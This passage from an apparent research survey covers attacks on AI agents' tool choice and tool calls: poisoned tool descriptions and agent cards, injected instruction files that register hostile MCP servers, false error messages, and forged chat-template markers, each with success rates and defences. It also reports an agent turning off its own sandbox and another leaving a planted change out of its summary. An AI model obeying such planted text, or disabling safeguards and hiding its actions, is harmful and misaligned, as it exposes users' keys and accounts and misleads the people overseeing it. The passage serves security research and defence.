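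Both defences train a model not to follow instructions in the data. But a model has to use the tool descriptions to choose a tool, because it has little other information about them. If it learned to ignore the descriptions, it would be safe from ToolHijacker but unable to choose tools sensibly.

Known-answer detection gives a model the text under test, with an instruction to ignore it and repeat a set phrase. If the model fails to repeat the phrase, the text probably contains a competing instruction. This method missed every malicious entry. Perplexity detection flags text that is hard for a language model to predict, and the windowed version checks a few tokens at a time so that the normal text around an odd phrase doesn't mask it. On MetaTool, windowed detection missed 85.71% of gradient-free entries and 57.14% of gradient-based ones. On ToolBench, it missed 100% and 71.43%, respectively.

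Each of those percentages is based on only seven entries, so they are less precise than they look. The 85.71% means the detector missed six of the seven. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to almost 100%, which is enough to show that the detector is unreliable but too wide to give a precise miss rate.

### Filling the whole list

In ToolHijacker, the malicious tool competes with genuine tools on the list. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) describes an attacker who fills every place on the list instead. In the Oslo example, the attacker would publish three tools that all score above 0.82. The list would then contain no genuine weather tool, so any tool the model called would be malicious.

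This takes more entries, so the attacker looks for descriptions that each sit close to many requests. An LLM writes candidates for small batches of sample requests, and a program keeps the ones that add the most coverage. If N(q) is the number of hostile entries within a set distance of request q, and B is the most entries the attacker can publish, the program tries to maximise

Σ min{k, N(q)}, using at most B entries

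The minimum stops the program from using more entries on a request that already has k. On ToolBench, the attack succeeded up to 95% of the time when hostile tools made up about 1% of the library.

Defences that help the model choose better can't restore a genuine tool that never reached it. The model can still decline to call any tool, and then the attacker has only blocked the task. ToolFlood needs a catalogue that lets one party publish perhaps hundreds of tools, so limits on publishing would hinder it more than ToolHijacker, which needs one entry per task.

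### Persuasion without a hidden order

Many MCP applications skip retrieval and show the model every connected tool, so an attacker only has to get the model to choose their tool. *MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a seller who does this for profit by publishing a paid server and wording its description so that agents choose it over competing servers.

The experiment put one such server beside five others that did the same job, so an even choice would give it 16.67% of the calls. It covered eight kinds of server, five models and ten requests per server. Adding a sentence that called the tool the best in the world got the server chosen for every request in almost all settings.

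Such a boast is easy to spot, so the team also had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions in four advertising styles, then refine them over several rounds to sound less exaggerated. The averages across the four styles varied widely by model:

| Model | Share of requests won |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.75% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73.75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.81% |
| GPT-4o | 22.19% |

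Every model except GPT-4o chose the "authoritative" style, which presents the tool's description as expert advice or a user's recommendation, for at least 95% of requests. GPT-4o chose the exaggerated style less often than it would have by choosing at random.

The refined advertisements were also hard to detect. A panel of five LLMs flagged as suspicious 37.5% of the "best in the world" descriptions, 10% of the original, honest ones, and at most 5% of the refined ones.

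Ordinary competition could lead to the same behaviour. In *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a legitimate provider who sees how often agents pick each tool, rewrites its tool's name and description, and keeps the version picked most often. With five comparable tools, this raised a tool's share of selections from about 20% to 81.6% on DeepSeek, but only to 34.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. These figures overstate the method's typical effect because they are the best of up to ten rounds. A fixed paragraph of boasts did better on five of the six models, reaching 89.5% on Grok 3 Mini. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) also reports that some edits made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool ten times as often.

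### Where advertising ends

It is hard to say which of these descriptions are attacks. *MCP-38* lists words such as "recommended", "most secure" and "fastest" among the signs of preference manipulation, but a developer whose tool is the fastest has good reason to say so. Honest developers will also test and revise their wording, because agents use well-described tools better.

Intent isn't a practical test either, because registry operators can see only the text and perhaps the code. Two narrower rules seem more workable. A description should not make false claims, and it should describe the tool without telling the agent what to choose. The fixed paragraph in the ToolTweak experiments breaks both rules, because it claims an OpenAI endorsement and 100,000 users for any tool it is attached to, and tells the agent to call the tool whenever possible. MPMA's authoritative style often breaks the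 first rule, because MPMA asks GPT-4o to make the text seem to come from an expert or another trusted source, whether or not one has recommended the tool.

These rules would still allow a flattering description that is true, or too vague to be false. When the agent picks the better-advertised tool, the user loses little if the tools are equally good, but is worse off if the favoured one costs more, works less well or contains malicious code. Competitors lose business. Wang's team estimates that loss at over $200,000 a year for web-search servers alone, but this figure depends on guesses about how many users pay and how often they search.

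A platform could reduce the advantage by rewriting every tool description in the same plain style, without having to decide who is cheating. Sneh and colleagues found that paraphrasing and perplexity filtering both made agents choose more evenly among similar tools. But a paraphrase may keep a false claim of expert approval, so the platform would still need to check important claims or rank tools by how well they perform.

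Manipulative descriptions may sometimes backfire when most competing tools use them. When six of eight time servers had such descriptions, DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini always selected a plainly described one, and their outputs cited a preference for the most straightforward tool. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still selected a server with a manipulative description. The test covered only time servers, so it is weak evidence that competition would generally make manipulation ineffective.

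### Choosing among agents

Orchestrators that delegate work to outside agents face the same problem with agent cards, the self-descriptions that agents publish under A2A. The orchestrator puts the cards' text into a model's context and asks the model which agent should get the task. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (April 2025) warned that a forged card on a lookalike domain could attract sensitive tasks.

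Choosing the wrong agent can do more damage than choosing the wrong tool, because an agent may receive a whole task and its background information rather than only the arguments of a call. The orchestrator then passes the agent's answer to the user or uses it in later steps.

The security company LevelBlue demonstrated the attack with four dummy agents in *Agent In the Middle*. A user asked for the value of a pound in dollars. One agent converted currency, but the orchestrator picked a rogue agent whose card described it as good at everything and included a request to be chosen every time. The orchestrator's model wrote that the currency agent was directly relevant, but chose the rogue for its supposed versatility. The rogue could have collected the user's data or returned a false exchange rate. LevelBlue reported a single run and no success rate. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026)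 demonstrates a related attack, in which the card contains hidden instructions to the orchestrator's model.

In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of an agent's card affects whether a model selects it. They duplicated the card of a flight-booking agent, changed one feature at a time, and had GPT-4o and a Gemini model choose an agent for 106 booking tasks. The models chose the card that repeated its description three times in 89.6% of cases, and chose a shorter name over a padded one 96.7% of the time. They chose a positive description over a negative one about 98% of the time, but few real agents describe themselves negatively. When two descriptions had similar tones, the models still chose the slightly more positive one 84% of the time.

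*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested forged cards on the A2A project's official sample system, adapted for travel, healthcare and finance. The attack succeeded about 82% of the time. Each trial mixed one genuine card with ten forgeries and counted any wrong choice as a success for the attacker, so an orchestrator choosing at random would fail about 91% of the time. The models did only slightly better than chance at spotting the genuine card, and the result does not mean that a single forgery would win 82% of tasks.

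In another test, an agent published an honest-looking card that omitted some of its abilities. The system never detected this, so the attack scored 100%, and performance on ordinary tasks fell, including from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare. No check on the card's text could have caught the attack, because the problem was in what the agent did afterwards.

### Cards found in public

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) looked for real examples by probing 36.1 million web domains, and found 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers independently judged the text of each card and, after discussion, labelled 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency agent. Its otherwise ordinary marketing text included a statement that the agent should be the top recommendation whenever someone wanted tools of that kind.

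That sentence breaks the rule against telling the agent what to choose, but there is no evidence that the company's agent does anything harmful. The reviewers disagreed on ten cards, each time about whether the card was benign or merely suspicious. Even with written criteria, they found it hard to tell strong marketing from mild manipulation.

The team then tested nine LLMs as automatic reviewers. They made ten altered copies of each of 60 benign cards, one for each type of attack. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. It caught all the attempts to influence the ranking, while Claude Opus 4.8 caught 75%, GPT-5.4 mini 52% and the small model Phi-4 17%.

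The 60 originals seem to have been unusually easy to recognize as benign. Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged 5.0% of them, but 25.9% of the 282 benign cards they were drawn from. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 5.0% of the 282, and because malicious cards are rare, about a third of all the cards it flagged were benign. These tests measure whether a reviewer notices manipulation, not how often a card would fool an orchestrator.

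A digital signature would not settle such cases, since the cryptocurrency company could have signed its own request to be the top recommendation.

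## August 2025 onward: injected instructions register new tools

An attacker using ToolHijacker has to publish a hostile tool and hope that agents choose it. An agent that can edit files may register the tool for the attacker, because its tool registry is often just a configuration file on the same computer. If injected text gets the agent to add an entry to that file, later sessions load the attacker's tool as part of the user's own setup, and a function-call injection that would have ended with the session becomes registry poisoning.

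### From a web page to a new tool

Suppose the Oslo agent can also edit files, and its user asks it to summarise a web page. Part of the page looks like set-up instructions for a tool called `format_notes`. The attack has four stages, and a different check could stop each one:

| Stage | What happens | Check that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Content read | The agent reads the false set-up instructions | Accept set-up instructions only from sources the user has chosen |
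| Configuration written | The agent adds `format_notes` to its tool configuration | Hold the change back until the user approves the exact entry |
| Server launched | The host runs the command in the new entry | Run only a command identical to the approved one, with limited access to files and the network |
| Descriptions loaded | The server's tool descriptions enter the model's context, now and in later sessions | Load only descriptions that match an approved copy |

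The launch can do the most damage, because the host runs the entry's command with the user's permissions. The command could copy the user's private keys before the model sees any tool description, and it doesn't have to start a working server. If it does start one, the attacker can also use tool poisoning.

The model usually has to tell false set-up instructions from ordinary text, but ordinary code can make the other three checks. These three checks work only if the agent cannot turn them off. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test in which Cursor's sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, blocked an attacker's command. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the attacker's page contained no instruction to do so.

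### Two flaws in Cursor

In August 2025, researchers disclosed two flaws in how Cursor handled its MCP configuration. The first let injected text add a server. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) demonstrated it with a copy of Cursor connected to Slack. The attacker posted a message in a public channel, and the agent read it through the Slack tool. The message led the agent to "improve" the configuration by adding an entry. Cursor saved this suggested edit to disk before the user had answered and immediately ran the command in the entry, so rejecting the edit did not prevent the command from running.

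MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), the entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, describes the fault a little differently. Cursor required approval before an agent edited a dotfile, a file that usually holds settings, but not before it created one. An agent could therefore write an MCP configuration without approval in any project that lacked one. If Abu is right about suggested edits, the approval step for existing files gave little protection either. Abu reports that version 1.3 fixed the flaw, while MITRE gives 1.3.9. The MITRE record listed no known exploitation as of 5 August 2025.

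The second flaw, described by Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) in *CVE-2025-54136*, needed no injection. Cursor required the user to approve a new MCP entry but tied that approval only to the entry's name. An attacker with write access to a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and replace its command. Cursor ran the new command without further approval, and again each time the colleague opened the project. This is a rug pull that changes the launch command instead of the tool's description.

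This attack required more access than the Slack attack. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, the attacker had to be able to change a project whose server the user had already approved, or to write files on the user's machine.

Cursor's update of 29 July 2025 made any change to an entry trigger a new approval request. Charikov and colleagues found that even an added space triggered one. Neither this check nor pinning a description covers code that a server downloads when it starts.

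### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents also read instructions from files in the folder where they start. OpenAI's Codex reads `AGENTS.md`, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`. Developers use these files to explain how a project works, so the agent treats their contents as instructions to follow.

In October 2026, Forever Security reported finding a hostile `AGENTS.md` in a customer's Downloads folder. A coding agent had tried to follow it and install a malicious package, but Forever's software stopped it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that a website can save a file to that folder without a click or permission. Operating systems make users approve a downloaded program before it runs, but a text file doesn't trigger that protection.

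Forever then reproduced the attack on Codex:

1. A test page saved the file to the Downloads folder.
2. A user started Codex there and gave it an ordinary task.
3. Before beginning the task, Codex added a server called "project tools" to its own configuration and installed the attacker's package.
4. The configuration applied to the whole computer, so later sessions loaded the server whichever folder the user opened, as Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports.

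Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. In most of these tests, the code was a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. Forever ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Codex refused a short request to install a package but accepted one inside a long, dull set of engineering guidelines.

The 90% applies only once the file is in place and the user has started Codex in a trusted folder. Downloads counts as trusted after the user has worked there, which may be fairly common. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. Forever never established how the original file reached its customer's computer, according to Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma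 ChatGPT Codex*. The test page shows that a website could have put it there.

Claude Code was harder to fool, and the attack that worked did not register a tool. Forever wrote a `CLAUDE.md` asking the agent to save a settings change that sent its model requests to the attacker's server, and the agent did so about half the time. The server then received the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, the server could also pose as the model and return function calls, which Claude Code would run as if Claude had written them.

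Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as designed. Clubic reports that both companies advise users to start agents in the project's own folder and keep approvals and sandboxes on, though Help Net Security attributes similar advice to Forever. The researchers' argument is more convincing for reading the file than for what Codex did next, because Codex could follow project instructions and still refuse to let a file in one folder change the settings for every folder.

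In April 2026, NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* had described a related attack, in which a malicious code library wrote its own `AGENTS.md`. The file made Codex add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that this added little to the risk of a compromised library, whose code was already running. That reasoning would not apply to the Downloads attack, where the attacker starts with only a text file.

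### How often agents act on a false error

Forever tested a few files on two products. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger experiment on how often hostile text makes a coding agent do something harmful. The attacker controls one part of a shared software project, such as the service behind a website, but has no access to the victim's computer. When the victim's agent tests its code against that service, the service returns an error message with a false remedy, a disguise also used in control-flow hijacking.

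The agents had to repair a failing test in a small to-do-list application. The researchers tried ten attacks, including installing an untrusted package, sending out a planted key, and adding the attacker's key to a list of authorised logins. They ran each attack 15 times for each combination of four programming languages and five models, for a total of 3,000 trials. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the action, which happened in 2,845 trials (94.8%). Success rates ranged from 86.3% on GPT-5.4 mini to 99.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

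A further test used three of the attacks and kept the hostile text identical while changing where the agent met it. Each figure below comes from 45 trials:

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error returned to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Agents apparently give more weight to advice when it responds to something they have just done. But the gap could have other causes. The text was written as recovery advice, so it may have looked out of place in a document, and a live service can repeat its message whenever the agent retries.

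The ten attacks worked less often on finished products, at 61.3% on Codex with GPT-5.4 mini and 58.7% on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Both products ran with settings that let them act without human approval, and both almost always installed the untrusted package. Neither added the attacker's login key when given explicit commands, but when given vaguer repair advice, Codex added it in 33.3% of trials and Claude Code in 40.0%. Of the ten attacks, adding the key most resembles registering a tool, because it adds an entry to a list that the computer will later trust. None of the ten wrote to an MCP configuration, so the CARI figures do not measure how often that would work.

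Fu and colleagues also showed that hostile text can outlast a session without any change to the configuration. An agent that received the false error created a new test file containing a copy of the instruction. A fresh agent with no shared history ran the file, followed the instruction and wrote another copy. All three models tested kept this going for the full five steps, which shows that it is possible but not how often it would happen. Some real workflows have the weakness that this copying depends on. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that when several Codex stages share a workspace, later stages treat what earlier ones wrote as trusted context.

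Prompts were a poor defence. A general warning about unsafe error messages left the attack success rate at 94.7% on Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% on GPT-5.4 mini. A detailed policy forbidding particular actions cut those rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate tasks. Installing a package may be the right repair or an attack, depending on who asked for it, and a list of forbidden actions doesn't capture that difference.

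The method also works through MCP. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes how the security company Tenet planted false reports in Sentry, a service that collects software errors. When developers asked Claude Code, Cursor or Codex to fix the errors, the agents ran the commands in the reports 85% of the time.

### Is the launch command a design flaw?

Cursor fixed its two flaws in the editor. In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that MCP itself needed fixing. The report concerns the official development kits for adding MCP to software. To start a local server, these kits run whatever command the configuration contains.

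OX first noticed this in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users specify their own local server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that any command entered in that specification ran on the service's host machine, even if no MCP server started. OX traced the behaviour through a LangChain adapter to the official MCP code. OX also ran commands on the live services of six companies, and its reports led to public catalogue entries for ten flaws rated high or critical.

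Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports OX's estimate that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. The 150 million in the headline is the number of downloads of affected software, and many of those copies may never accept a command from an outsider.

Anthropic and LangChain both called this expected behaviour. OX quoted Anthropic as saying the issue was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic also said developers were responsible for checking commands before passing them to the kit. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with adapters that start local servers.

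Anthropic's argument depends on who writes the configuration. People who edit the file on their own computers gain no new power, because they could already run the same command. A commenter on Hackaday's *How Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol Allows For Easy Remote Execution* (2026) noted that web servers will also run a destructive program if their owner configures them to. But on a public service like GPT Researcher, a stranger may supply the command, and the machine's owner never sees a request for permission. In the first Cursor flaw, the agent wrote the entry, and Cursor ran it before the user could refuse.

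OX's argument depends on whether the kits could block harmful commands and still start legitimate servers. That would be difficult, because a kit has to run a command to find out whether it starts a server. Filtering is also unreliable. The agent-building tool Flowise allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but Hackaday reports that OX bypassed these restrictions with standard options of `npx`, an ordinary program for running packages.

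OX is more convincing about defaults. It argues that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security specialists, cannot each be expected to discover the danger, but one change to the kits would reach them all. For example, the kits could refuse to run a command unless the application confirmed that it came from a trusted source. A careless developer could still confirm every command, but would have to decide to do so.

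Some developers struggle to secure this kind of software. In *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, Trent (2026) describes two critical flaws in Langflow, one of the products OX had exploited. IBM disclosed both in October 2026. One gave full administrator access to anyone who sent a request to the login page's automatic sign-in, even after earlier attempts to fix it. Developers may now have more to secure. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the July 2026 revision of MCP shifted more of the responsibility for enforcement from the protocol to developers.

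### What the user agrees to

"Explicit user permission" protects users only if they know what they are permitting. In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI examined the permission prompts in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports that all four could start MCP servers listed in a project's files after the user pressed Enter at a single prompt. Gemini CLI's prompt named the servers, but Copilot CLI's didn't mention MCP. An earlier version of Claude Code warned that a project could run code through MCP and let the user trust the folder with MCP turned off. Newer versions ask only whether the user trusts the folder.

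An approval prompt may show a different action from the one the agent will take. In Adversa AI's *SymJack*, the user approves what looks like copying a video into a documentation folder. The copy registers a hostile MCP server, which starts the next time the user opens the agent.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports about their products' built-in browsers, pointing to the same kind of trust prompt. In response, Forever's Gal Weizman told Help Net Security that everyone accepts the prompt because a coding agent is unusable if they refuse. A better prompt would display the command and ask again whenever the command changed, as Cursor now does, but it would not stop every attack. The Hacker News (2026) describes one that put its instructions in a project's README, an ordinary text file, and so never triggered Claude Code's folder warning.

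Many software teams run Claude Code automatically on a server to review proposed code changes, and in that mode no approval prompt appears. Adversa AI showed that an outsider could include a malicious MCP configuration in a proposed change and make the server run the attacker's program, with access to any passwords and signing keys on that server.

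## September 2025 onward: forged markers and repeated text become tool calls

Most of the attacks described so far depend on the content of the hostile text, such as an error that needs fixing or a rule about email. Two later attacks depend more on its format. In the first, an attacker forges template markers in a tool result, which can make the model treat hostile text as a message from the user or the system and write a real call. In the second, an attacker gets the model to copy out text in the call format. This may work without deceiving the model, because the software runs the copied text as if it were the model's own tool call.

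### A forged turn inside a tool result

Suppose the Oslo agent calls `get_weather`, and the service returns "3 °C, light rain" followed by the marker that ends a tool result. The returned text then continues with a forged system turn containing an instruction to prioritize what follows, and a forged user turn containing a request to send a copy of the forecast to a second address. The orchestrator receives all of this as one tool result, but the model receives a sequence of tokens that looks like a finished tool result followed by a system message and a user message.

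Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured how much forged markers add to an injection's success rate. They started with an ordinary injection, which was an order to ignore earlier instructions followed by the attacker's request. They wrapped the order in the target model's system markers and the request in its user markers without changing the wording, so any change in the success rate came from the markers. The markers are meant to move the attacker's text up the instruction hierarchy that models learn in training, where tool results rank lowest.

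The main tests used six open-weight models and the two 2024 benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, forged markers | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
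| GPT-oss 120B | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Average | 15.13% | 45.90% | 5.18% | 32.05% |

On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 never followed the plain-text injection, but it followed the same words more than half the time when they came with forged markers. Testing only plain-text injections would have missed this vulnerability.

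Forged labels barely changed the attack success rate against Grok-2 on InjecAgent. Chang and colleagues attribute this to Grok-2's template, which labels turns with ordinary words and a light separator, so a forged label carries little authority. This can only be part of the explanation, because the same labels tripled the success rate on AgentDojo.

The attack also disrupted the user's own task, which might alert them. Qwen3 completed 80.7% of AgentDojo tasks with no attack, 50.9% with the plain injection and 28.3% with forged markers.

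Forged markers also let an attacker fake a whole conversation. Jailbreaks often persuade a model over several messages, but an attacker who can only plant text on a web page gets one message. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write seven-turn dialogues in which a user explains why the attacker's request is necessary and an assistant agrees to it, then put each dialogue inside a single tool result. With forged markers, the dialogues succeeded 52.33% of the time on InjecAgent and about 39% on AgentDojo, compared with about 8% and 20% as plain text. On AgentDojo, however, the dialogues with markers succeeded less often against Llama 4 and Kimi-K2 than the request alone with markers.

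In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) classify injections by how attackers construct them. They treat fake markers and fake dialogue as ways of changing a text's apparent source, and reasons to comply as a separate mechanism. The *ChatInject* dialogues use both. Many attacks combine mechanisms, and 1,633 of the labelled attack templates pair a forged source with direct manipulation of the instruction.

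### Forged tool-call markers

Some templates mark tool calls as well as turns. In another variant, Chang and colleagues ended the hostile text with a short passage inside the target model's tool-call markers. The passage presented the attacker's request as the user's own and mentioned the tools the request would need.

On GLM-4.5, this scaffold raised the success rate from 57.3% to 72.2% on InjecAgent, where the attacker knows the tools' names. On AgentDojo the attacker does not know them, so the passage mentioned only "certain tools", but the rate still rose from 20.3% to 36.0%. GPT-oss was an exception, as its rate on AgentDojo fell slightly from 51.4% to 47.4%.

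The scaffold only makes the model more likely to write the function call. It is not a call, even though it sits inside the markers for one. The orchestrator's parser examines what the model writes, so text in a tool result can't start a tool directly.

### Attacking a model with an unknown template

An attacker may not know which model an agent runs on, and the makers of closed models keep their templates private, so Chang and colleagues tested each template on other models. On InjecAgent, attacks on the open models often succeeded less with another model's template than with plain text. Attacks on GLM-4.5 succeeded in 57.2% of cases with its own markers, but in no more than 0.3% with any other model's. Templates transferred better when they resembled the target model's own. Attacks on Kimi-K2 succeeded 53.7% of the time with Qwen3's markers, compared with 67.3% with Kimi-K2's own.

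Borrowed markers also worked on some closed models. On AgentDojo, the template of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's template raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much harder to attack this way. The best template reached 10.3%, and five of the seven templates did worse than plain text.

Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models use templates similar to those of open models in the same family, but the evidence is mixed. On InjecAgent, the template from Google's Gemma 3 worked best on Grok-3 (50.9%), while Grok-2's template reached 19.7%.

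An attacker who can't identify the model can also place markers from several templates side by side. This mixture worked better than plain text on all three models tested.

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, replaced guessing with a search. Their program, Phantom, works in four steps:

1. It starts from 78 public templates, which language models rewrite into 3,833 variants.
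2. Fixed rules alter details such as brackets, spacing, capital letters and encoding, bringing the total to more than 20,000.
3. A small model converts each template into a short list of numbers, so that similar templates get similar numbers.
4. An optimiser uses the results of earlier trials to choose which numbers to try next, converts them back into a template, and tests it. The main experiments allowed 100 rounds of this.

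Each trial is a harmless test of whether a model accepts forged history. The tester tells the model to number its replies, and the model gives reply 1. The model then reads a document containing a forged exchange in which it appears to give reply 2. If it labels its next reply 3 rather than 2, it has accepted the forgery as part of the conversation.

On AgentDojo, Phantom's templates succeeded 79.76% of the time on average, compared with 54.09% for an unoptimised template from a related open model and 39.86% for a plain-language injection. The targets included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, so these rates may not apply to the best current systems.

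Deng and colleagues also tested defences in AgentDojo's office environment. On Qwen-Flash, Phantom succeeded in 55.84% of cases with no defence, 54.55% when the orchestrator put delimiters around outside text, and 50.00% when a filter stripped tags. The filter did little because the search had found templates that did not match its rules. Chang and colleagues had seen the same weakness when they randomly altered a tenth of a template's characters. The change could get the template past an exact-match filter, and the attack still worked better than plain text.

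A trained injection detector cut Phantom's success rate on Qwen-Flash to 12.34%, but it also made agents much less useful. During plain-language attacks, GPT-4o completed 77.92% of the users' tasks without the detector and 37.01% with it.

Outside the benchmark, Deng and colleagues tested 942 commercial agents at a large technology company and found 70 flaws, which the vendors confirmed. One agent may have several flaws, so these figures don't give a success rate. In another case, they planted hostile text in the comments on public web pages. When an agent on a cloud desktop opened one of these pages to summarise it, the text gave them full control of the desktop. These cases show that forged templates work on real products.

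### One marker, two encodings

A forged marker might have authority because of how it looks or because of the tokens the model receives. A tokenizer is a program that converts text into numbered tokens before the model processes it. It can convert Qwen3's turn-opening marker into one reserved token or into six ordinary subwords, the fragments it uses for any other text. Both versions decode to the same twelve characters and look identical in the logs.

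The model can respond very differently to the two encodings. It represents each token as a learned vector, which is a list of numbers. During the training that turns a model into an assistant, the reserved token's vector appears at the start of every real turn.

The tokenizer runs on the server, so the defender controls which encoding the model gets. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, confirmed that vLLM converted all six markers they tried into reserved tokens, even inside a tool result. They then compared three versions of each attack, all with exactly the same text:

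- Reserved: the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens.
- Split: the forged markers reach it as ordinary subwords.
- Matched: the forged markers stay reserved, but the tokenizer breaks up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt has as many tokens as the split version.

They define the identity gap as

Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split)

Splitting a marker removes the reserved tokens and also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer. Dividing the same text into different tokens can change a model's behaviour even when no markers are involved, so comparing only the reserved and split versions could confuse the two effects. The matched version is needed to separate them because it has the same text and length as the split version but differs in whether the markers are reserved.

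The table gives results from InjecAgent. The first three columns of figures are success rates for attacks that do direct harm. "Plain words" means an injection that labels its roles in ordinary text.

| Model | Matched | Split | Plain words | Gap, direct harm | Gap, data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 points | 50.2 points |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 points | 65.5 points |
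| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 points | 39.3 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 points | 0.5 points |

The extra length made almost no difference, since the matched and reserved versions differed by at most 1.7 points. On three of the four model families, the reserved tokens raised attack success by 39 to 66 points. On Llama 3.1 and Seed-OSS, forged markers without reserved tokens were less effective than plain words.

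Qwen3 8B was different because the attack's success depended mostly on the text of the markers. The model normally reasons before acting, and that reasoning may lead it to interpret the text as a new turn. When Zhan and colleagues turned the reasoning off, the split attack's success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, and the gap widened to about 50 points.

Deng and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a test on the same model. When they split the markers into single characters, the probability of the attacker's call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%, so they concluded that an attack needs tag-like syntax but not particular tokens. Zhan and colleagues repeated the split, and it cut the share of successful attacks by 54 percentage points.

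The earlier measure had little chance of detecting this. It covered only cases where the attack already worked, and in the repeat on Qwen3, the probability of the attacker's call started above 99% in every such case. On Llama 3.1, the same measure fell by 40 points. The later study is more convincing because it counts the calls that models wrote, but Deng and colleagues were right that a marker's appearance can be enough on some models.

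Another experiment kept every token and changed only the vector the model received at each marker. On Llama 3.1, the attack still succeeded 96.1% of the time with the vector of a different reserved token, and 98.4% with the vector of the most similar ordinary token. With the average of the marker's subword vectors, it succeeded only 58.4% of the time. The marker's authority therefore seems to come from the vector rather than the token's identity.

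Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat such a vector as the sign of a new message. As evidence, they report that the assistant version favoured the reserved markers more than its base model did in all three pairs they compared.

The gap also appeared in AgentDojo's full tasks, although the attacks succeeded less often there. It was 10.3 points for Qwen3 8B across all four environments, slightly more than on InjecAgent, and 12.4 points for Llama 3.1 on banking tasks, far less than on InjecAgent.

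### A safeguard that skips tool markers

Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that encodes special tokens as ordinary text, which should weaken an attack by splitting forged markers into ordinary tokens. But the option covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special, and many configurations declare the system and user markers special but not the markers for tool calls and tool results.

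Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option missed at least one marker of this kind. The count includes markers around a model's reasoning, so it slightly overstates the problem for tool markers alone. The option missed none of these markers in the configurations for Llama 3.1 and GPT-oss.

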